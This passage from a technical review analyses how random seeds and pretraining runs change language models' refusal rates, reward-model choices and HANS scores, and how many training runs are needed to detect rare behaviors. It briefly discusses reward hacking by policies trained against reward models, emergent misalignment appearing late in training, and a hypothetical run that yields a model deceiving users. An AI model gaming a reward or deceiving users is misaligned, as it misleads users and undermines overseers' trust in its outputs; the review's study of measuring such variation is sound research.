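A correlation between profiles doesn't reflect how often a model refuses overall. If a new seed made a model five percentage points less likely to refuse each request, its profile would still correlate perfectly with the old one. Chang and colleagues therefore analyzed the average non-refusal rate separately. The data recipe accounted for 49% of its variance across models, the pretraining run for 32% and the post-training seed for 19%. These shares are uncertain. The 95% interval for the post-training seed is 11% to 37%, and with a different judge the pretraining run accounted for more of the variance than the recipe.

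The 12 models from the main data recipe show how weakly profile and level can be linked. The table gives the percentage of answers the judge counted as non-refusals. The true percentages are probably much lower, because the judge misses many refusals.

| Pretraining run | Post-training seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9 | 47.5 | 51.2 | 46.9 | 48.4 |
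| 2 | 48.2 | 50.6 | 49.7 | 46.8 | 48.8 |
| 3 | 46.3 | 49.5 | 51.0 | 50.8 | 49.4 |

Average refusal rates differ by only one point across the three pretraining runs, but by up to 4.7 points across post-training seeds of the same run. Each rate is based on about 64,000 answers, so sampling noise is at most 0.2 points. In this recipe, the order of the post-training examples caused nearly all the variation in how often models refused, but it hardly changed which requests they refused.

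A side experiment with another model, OLMo 2 1B, shows that data order can have a larger effect on some kinds of request. Chang and colleagues changed the seed only in the second stage of post-training, which uses preference pairs. On harmless requests that look harmful, the refusal rates with three seeds were 37.3%, 29.7% and 30.9%. Repeating the first run with the same seeds gave 36.7%, so hardware noise is an unlikely cause of the gap. *Safety for Whom?* also found its largest seed differences on harmless requests.

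The order of training examples seems to make a model more or less likely to refuse overall, while the ranking of requests by likelihood of refusal stays much the same. A similar shift in threshold could explain part of the spread in HANS scores.

### Reward models with equal accuracy

A reward model is a language model that developers fine-tune on human comparisons so that it gives better answers higher scores. They then use it to select answers or to train another model. Both uses favor the highest-scoring answers, including those the reward model overrates, a problem known as reward hacking.

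In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested whether reward models with equal accuracy agree when used this way. They pretrained T5, a Google language model, five times at each of three sizes and fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. Changing the pretraining seed also changed the pretraining text. On held-out comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, the largest reward models, with three billion weights, averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points.

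The standard training method has an exact form of underspecification built in. For a prompt $x$, the reward $r$ gives the probability that people prefer answer $y_2$ to $y_1$ as

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_2)-r(x,y_1))}}.$$

The fit depends only on the difference between rewards, so adding the same constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt leaves it unchanged. Reward models trained with different seeds can therefore differ by a constant on each prompt. Eisenstein and colleagues removed this harmless disagreement with a small penalty that keeps rewards near zero.

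The remaining disagreement was large. When the largest reward models each chose the best of 64 summaries, two models from the same pretrained copy agreed 43% of the time, and two from different copies agreed 26% of the time. Chance agreement would be under 2%, but changing only the fine-tuning seed still changed more than half of the choices. Many of the 64 summaries may have been nearly equally good, so the size of the reward differences also matters. The average reward was 0.67 for a random summary. For a chosen summary, it was 2.88 from the model that chose it, 2.63 from models with the same pretraining, and 2.35 from models with different pretraining. Training a language model against one of the reward models reduced the reward models' agreement further.

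### Ensembles and the errors that seeds share

Averaging several reward models should cancel some of their errors, but it can't remove the errors they share, as with correlated answers on HANS. It therefore helps to choose models whose errors are less correlated. Eisenstein and colleagues compared ensembles of five reward models that differed in their fine-tuning seeds with ensembles of five that differed in their pretraining seeds. The win rate in the table is how often the summary chosen from 64 candidates beat one from the unaligned model, according to a larger reward model.

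| Weights per reward model | Single model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |

The larger reward model was trained on the same human comparisons, so it may share some of the errors it was meant to detect. With PaLM 2 as a separate judge, pretraining ensembles again did better on summaries, but the two kinds of ensemble did not differ significantly when selecting answers in a dialogue task.

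Some errors were common to every seed. About 8% of the answers in the dialogue data were lists, but after training against the ensemble, roughly half of the model's answers were. Training for better summaries doubled their length. These are what D'Amour and colleagues call structural failures, so averaging over seeds can't remove them.

Later researchers have mostly looked for ensembles that use fewer computing resources. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes several approaches, including sets of LoRA adapters, averaging the weights of several reward models, and small output layers on one shared network. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the studies of LoRA and weight averaging they cite used ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning, so those studies don't test whether separate pretraining runs would improve the ensembles further.

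### Why fine-tuning seeds seem to matter more in BERT

The BERT results seem to show the opposite. In MultiBERTs, fine-tuning accounted for about 65% of the variance in individual HANS answers. The other studies allow similar calculations. The first percentage in each row is the difference between models from the same pretraining run, divided by the difference between models from separate pretraining runs.

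| Measure | Fine-tuning or post-training seed | Pretraining run |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 64 summaries, largest T5 reward models | 77% | 23% |
| Answers on HANS, BERT-base | 65% | 35% |
| Reward of the chosen summary, largest T5 reward models | 47% | 53% |
| How often models refuse, one billion weights | 37% | 63% |
| Which requests models refuse, one billion weights | 8% | 92% |

The choice of measure explains much of this. The top two rows count all-or-nothing choices, which a tiny change in a score can reverse. The two T5 rows come from the same models and summaries, yet the share due to fine-tuning falls from 77% to 47% when it is measured with rewards instead of choices.

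Chang and colleagues' data show the same pattern. Of the requests that one model fails to refuse at least 90% of the time, another model from the same pretraining run also fails to refuse 75% that often, compared with 61% for a model from a different run on the same data. By this measure, the post-training seed and sampling noise together account for 64% of the disagreement between models from different runs, almost the same as fine-tuning's share on HANS.

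Averaging also affects the comparison with BERT. The 17-point standard deviation in BERT was on swapped pairs alone, while the overall HANS score varied by only 1.5 points. The average refusal rate varied by a similar amount across post-training seeds, with a standard deviation of about two points in the 12-model table. However, the high correlation between profiles makes 17-point swings on many groups of requests unlikely, so some of the contrast with BERT is probably real.

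Differences between the tasks may explain the rest. MNLI contains very few examples that contradict the overlap heuristic, whereas the post-training data include many refusals, so refusing harmful requests is much closer to what the chat models were trained on. This explanation is plausible but untested. Researchers could test it by removing one category of harmful request from the safety data and checking whether seeds then diverge on that category.

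The amount of training is a less promising explanation. The first stage of post-training used about twice as many examples as MNLI but made only about 13,500 updates, compared with roughly 37,000 for BERT. No experiment isolates the effect of data size. Model size also looks like an unlikely explanation, because Chang and colleagues found the same pattern in models with 150 million weights, not much larger than BERT-base. Among these models, those from the same run correlated at 0.988 and those from different runs at 0.784.

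New layers are another untested possibility. BERT's fine-tuning seed also set the random starting weights of the classifier head, while Chang and colleagues' post-training seed did not set starting weights for any new layer. Two earlier results suggest that the head is not the main cause. Training the head first hardly changed the spread on HANS, and the speech models diverged despite starting from identical weights. A direct test would fine-tune the 150-million-weight DataDecide models on MNLI, one group with a shared fixed head and another with random starting heads, and compare their answers and label probabilities on HANS.

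## Interventions that reduce the variation, and how many runs are enough

An intervention reduces the variation only if it makes runs with different seeds produce more similar results. Fixing the seed makes a result easier to repeat, but it shows only one of the possible outcomes and leaves the variation between seeds unchanged. Reducing the variation is also different from raising the average. A change to training can add ten points to every run's score and leave the scores as far apart as before, or it can make all the runs give the same wrong answer.

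### A few hundred added examples

McCoy, Min and Linzen suggested that reducing the variability might require models with stronger inductive biases (built-in preferences for some solutions over others). In *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) kept BERT as it was and changed the training data. In their most successful method, they took a sentence from MNLI, swapped its subject and object, paired it with the original, and labeled the pair as not entailed. For example, they used "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" as the premise and "16 El Grecos contain this small collection" as the hypothesis.

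They added 101, 405 or 1,215 of these pairs to MNLI and fine-tuned BERT 15 times with each set. Every run with a given set used the same added pairs, so the runs differed only in the initial weights of the classifier head and the order of the data. The baseline was the 100 runs from *BERTs of a feather*. Accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84%.

| HANS pairs (mean accuracy) | No added pairs | 101 | 405 | 1,215 |
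|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-object swap, not entailed | 19% | 53% | 100% | 100% |
| Prepositional phrase, not entailed | 41% | 61% | 81% | 89% |
| Relative clause, not entailed | 33% | 53% | 77% | 83% |
| Conjunction, not entailed | 45% | 59% | 69% | 81% |
| Passive, not entailed | 1% | 4% | 29% | 13% |
| Passive, entailed | 100% | 99% | 67% | 67% |

These are means, and Min and colleagues show the individual runs only as dots in plots. For swapped pairs, however, the mean limits how much the runs can vary. A mean that rounds to 100% is at least 99.5%, so the shortfalls of all 15 runs add up to at most 7.5 points. No run can therefore have scored below 92.5%, and the standard deviation is at most about 2 points, compared with 17 in the baseline. The added pairs removed nearly all the variation on this template.

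We can infer much less about the variation between runs from the mean of 53% with 101 added pairs. Every run may have got about half the pairs right, which would give a standard deviation near zero, or half the runs may have got all of them right and the other half none, which would give one of about 50 points. Adding a small amount of informative data could therefore even increase the variation.

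The benefit extended to constructions that Min and colleagues had not added, which suggests that BERT already represented much of the relevant syntax and that the added pairs led it to use that syntax. With 1,215 added pairs, accuracy on entailed overlap pairs fell from 96% to 77%, but accuracy on non-entailed ones rose from 28% to 73%. The average of the two rose by 13 points, so a shifted threshold does not fully explain the change. On passives, however, the average fell from about 50% to 40%, below chance, apparently because the models had partly learned to treat reversed nouns as a sign of non-entailment, which is wrong for entailed passives.

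### Longer training and related datasets

Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, found that BERT can learn more from the counterexamples already in MNLI if it trains longer. They fine-tuned for 20 passes instead of the usual three or four. Accuracy on MNLI leveled off after three passes, while accuracy on HANS rose until about the tenth. Non-entailed training examples with high word overlap took more than 15 passes to reach near-zero loss.

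When Tu and colleagues removed the non-entailed examples with the most word overlap, accuracy on HANS fell toward chance, but removing the same number of examples at random did not lower it. They counted 727 non-entailed examples in which every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen had counted 261, possibly because they processed the text differently.

Longer training raised BERT-base's mean on HANS from a previously published 53.8% to 62.5%. Its effect on the spread is less clear, partly because the paper gives two standard deviations for the same five runs, 3.4 points in one table and 0.2 in another. The larger figure is much more plausible. The standard deviations for the three heuristics were 4.9, 4.8 and 1.2 points, so their average would vary by as little as 0.2 points only if gains on one heuristic almost exactly canceled losses on another. A standard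 deviation of 3.4 points is larger than the 1.5 that Zhou, Nie and colleagues found with ten seeds, so there's no sign that longer training made the runs more alike. Ginjala and colleagues found that extra passes increased the spread in the speech model. Longer training can also do harm, since some models in the emergent misalignment experiments became misaligned only late in training.

Tu and colleagues also trained on several related datasets at once, again with five seeds. These results are the most useful in their study for separating effects on the mean from effects on the spread, because they report both.

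| Model | Test | Mean, one dataset → several | Standard deviation, one dataset → several |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | HANS, lexical overlap | 75.8% → 89.5% | 4.9 → 1.9 |
| BERT-base | HANS, constituent | 59.1% → 61.9% | 4.8 → 2.3 |
| BERT-base | HANS, subsequence | 52.7% → 53.1% | 1.2 → 1.1 |
| BERT-base | PAWS-QQP | 36.1% → 45.9% | 0.8 → 2.1 |
| RoBERTa-base | HANS, lexical overlap | 88.5% → 90.3% | 2.0 → 1.2 |
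| RoBERTa-base | HANS, constituent | 70.0% → 64.8% | 2.3 → 3.1 |
| RoBERTa-base | HANS, subsequence | 63.9% → 63.5% | 1.4 → 4.9 |
| RoBERTa-base | PAWS-QQP | 42.6% → 51.7% | 1.9 → 1.2 |

The spread fell in five rows and rose in three. On PAWS-QQP, BERT's mean rose by ten points while its standard deviation more than doubled. That gain depended on a small number of counterexamples in the main dataset, QQP. When Tu and colleagues removed 228 of them from its 364,000 pairs, the mean fell from 45.9% to 38.2%.

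Five runs are too few to establish most of these changes in spread. If scores are normally distributed and two recipes have the same true spread, the larger standard deviation will be more than 3.1 times the smaller in one out of 20 comparisons with five runs per recipe. Only one of the eight rows exceeds that ratio, the *increase* for RoBERTa on subsequence pairs, and one such result in eight is not very surprising. Detecting a halved standard deviation 80% of the time would take about 18 runs of each recipe. The small number of runs may be why there is so little firm evidence that any intervention reduces variation, apart from dramatic cases like the swapped pairs and partial ones like the more varied data in the speech model.

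### Averaging the weights of several runs

Another approach is to train several copies and average their weights, which gives a single model that costs no more to run than one copy. If the copies are close enough that the model's label scores change almost linearly between them, the average model's scores will be close to the average of the copies' scores:

$$f\Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\theta_i\Big) \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f(\theta_i)$$

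Averaging several runs partly cancels the differences due to the seed. Scores would vary half as much between averages, each made from its own four runs, as between single runs. Errors that all the runs share would remain, as they did in ensembles of reward models.

The approximation can fail when the runs lie in different basins. Each layer's weights are adapted to the outputs of the layers before it, so averaging two incompatible runs can produce a network that works like neither. Juneja and colleagues suggest this could explain why weight averaging works less well for text classifiers than for image classifiers. With 88 of the 100 MNLI models in one cluster and 12 in the other, a random pair would include both clusters 21% of the time, and a random set of ten would 72% of the time. A set with only one or two members from the smaller cluster might still average to a good model, since the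 average would lie near the members from the larger cluster.

*Model Merging* (2026) describes averaging inside a linearly connected region as free of loss, but Juneja and colleagues point out that three models can be connected in pairs and still have higher loss in the middle, so checking every pair of models for a barrier isn't quite enough. Within the smaller MNLI cluster, blending two models considerably lowered the loss on the non-entailed overlap pairs but didn't consistently raise accuracy on them.

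In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned BERT and T5 on four text tasks, with 32 models per task that differed in training settings as well as seeds. Averaging the models helped less than it had for images, but averaging only those that improved results on validation data often beat the best single model.

Khan, R and P (2026) ran a cleaner test in *Altair-Nidhogg*, because their four copies of a 421-million-weight multiple-choice model differed only in the seed. Averaging all four changed accuracy by +0.3 points, with a 95% interval from −0.6 to +1.3. Accuracy dipped by 0.7 points along the one line they checked between two copies. The two-copy averages look like compromises, because two copies disagreed with each other on 9.5% of decisions but each disagreed with their average on only 5.2%.

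That is consistent with reduced variation but doesn't measure it. To measure it, researchers would have to train many separate groups of copies, average each group, and compare the averaged models on a challenge set. For LoRA models, Kozodoi and colleagues argue that noise specific to each model limits averaging more than barriers do, but they studied models trained on different domains.

### Choosing the best seed

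A developer could instead train many copies and keep the one that does best on a challenge set. This works only if the developer already knows which kind of unfamiliar input matters. Suppose scores on the selection test and on some other test have a correlation of $\rho$ across runs, and scores on the other test have a standard deviation of $\sigma$. With roughly normal scores, the best of ten runs on the first test will beat the average run on the second by about

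$$1.54\,\rho\,\sigma.$$

Templates in the variable HANS category had an average correlation of about 0.8. Choosing whichever of ten runs does best on swapped pairs should therefore add about 22 points on pairs with prepositional phrases, where the standard deviation was 18. But models that do well on overlap pairs tend to do worse on non-entailed constituent pairs, so the same choice would lower accuracy there.

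A seed that does well on one task may not do well on another. Zhou, Savova and Wang compared five seeds across two collections of language tasks and found that none was consistently better than the others. Dodge and colleagues' seed 12, which did well on all four of their tasks, is a possible exception.

The best run also needs to be scored again on a fresh test set, because the highest of many scores is partly luck. By Jordan's estimates for BERT-base on paraphrases, the best of 100 runs would appear about 2 points better than average but would actually be only about 0.14 points better. On HANS, the noise from having a limited number of questions is much smaller. The greater risk there is that the run would score well again on new pairs from the same templates, which would not test any other sentence pattern.

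Selecting among runs cannot add anything the runs have not already learned. The best of the 100 BERT runs scored 55% on the non-entailed overlap pairs, while the average run trained with 1,215 added pairs scored 73%.

### Runs needed to see a behavior

If a fraction $q$ of runs shows some behavior, the chance that $n$ independent runs all lack it is

$$(1-q)^n.$$

If a behavior appears in one run in ten, the probability that three runs all miss it is $0.9^3$, or 73%. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once takes 29 runs, the smallest $n$ for which $0.9^n$ is below 5%.

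| Share of runs with the behavior | Chance that 3 runs miss it | Chance that 10 runs miss it | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 20% | 51% | 11% | 14 |
| 10% | 73% | 35% | 29 |
| 5% | 86% | 60% | 59 |
| 1% | 97% | 90% | 299 |

These figures assume that the test always detects the behavior. If it detects only half the cases, a behavior that occurs in 10% of runs is as hard to find as one that occurs in 5%, and the number of runs needed rises from 29 to 59.

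The formula also gives an upper limit on the failure rate when no run fails. All 15 runs with 1,215 added pairs did well on swapped pairs, but this would still happen 5% of the time if the true failure rate were 18%. Including the 15 runs with 405 added pairs lowers the limit to about 10%.

### Runs needed to estimate an average

Estimating an average usually takes fewer runs. If single runs have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the standard error of the average over $n$ runs is $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. On the non-entailed overlap pairs, where $\sigma$ is 12 points, the standard error is 6.9 points for three runs, 3.8 for ten and 1.2 for 100. As a control, Min and colleagues added pairs of sentences with randomly shuffled words and random labels, using five runs for each amount. Average accuracy on the overlap pairs was 26%, 19% and 35%. A five-run average has a standard error of about 5 points,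 so these results are consistent with a baseline of 28% and no effect from the added pairs.

To compare two methods with the usual 5% significance threshold and an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $d$, each method needs roughly

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{d^2}$$

runs. A 10-point difference on the overlap pairs requires 23 runs per method. A 45-point improvement, like the one Min and colleagues achieved, requires only two, although two runs would be too few to estimate $\sigma$ itself. Ginjala and colleagues made the same sort of calculation for their speech model, and for one measure of differences between accents they arrived at 94 runs. They read that figure as "more than anyone will train".

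Collecting more answers from each model doesn't solve the problem. If each of $n$ models gives $m$ independent answers, and single answers have a variance of $\tau^2$, the variance of the overall average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n} + \frac{\tau^2}{nm}.$$

Scoring more answers reduces only the second term. When Ginjala and colleagues expanded their accent test from 2,333 recordings to 8,998, the error bar for a single run became nine times narrower, but the standard deviation between seeds fell only from 1.27 to 1.22.

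Nor can repeated fine-tuning of one pretrained model average out the effect of its pretraining run.

Running more seeds also doesn't remove systematic errors. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning for detecting unsafe prompts, using up to 15 seeds per condition. At conventional learning rates, full fine-tuning did 2 to 3 points better. On one of their two models, the gap closed when they used the same search to choose both methods' learning rates. More seeds at the original rates would not have revealed this. Comparing one run of each method is even less reliable. Alderete and colleagues cite simulations by Bouthillier and colleagues (2021) in which such comparisons missed three out of four real improvements.

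When compute is scarce, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* recommends repeating one recipe with a new seed before comparing recipes. This takes only one extra run and can reveal a large spread early. A small difference between the two runs doesn't rule out a large spread, though, because two runs will differ by less than half the true standard deviation about 28% of the time.

### Claims about a method and claims about a model

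The number of runs needed depends on what a researcher wants to claim. "This dataset makes models misaligned" and "this recipe preserves refusals" are claims about a training method, so they need several runs. An average may be enough if the claim is about the typical result. A claim that the method never produces some behavior needs many more runs, and even then the researcher can only put an upper limit on how often the behavior occurs.

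A company that releases one model needs to know how that model behaves, and it can test this directly without any retraining. If it were releasing the most harmful of the five Llama copies that Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned, it would learn little about that copy from the average of the five. The table above also applies to a single model's answers, with answers in place of runs. If a behavior appears in 1% of the model's answers to a given kind of prompt, 299 independent answers give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

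Other runs can still help a developer decide what to test. If one run in ten produces a model that deceives users in some unusual situation, a developer who has seen this in a discarded model knows to check for it in the one chosen for release. Passing that check is weak evidence about the next version if the developer retrains from the same starting point, because the new run is another draw from the same distribution.
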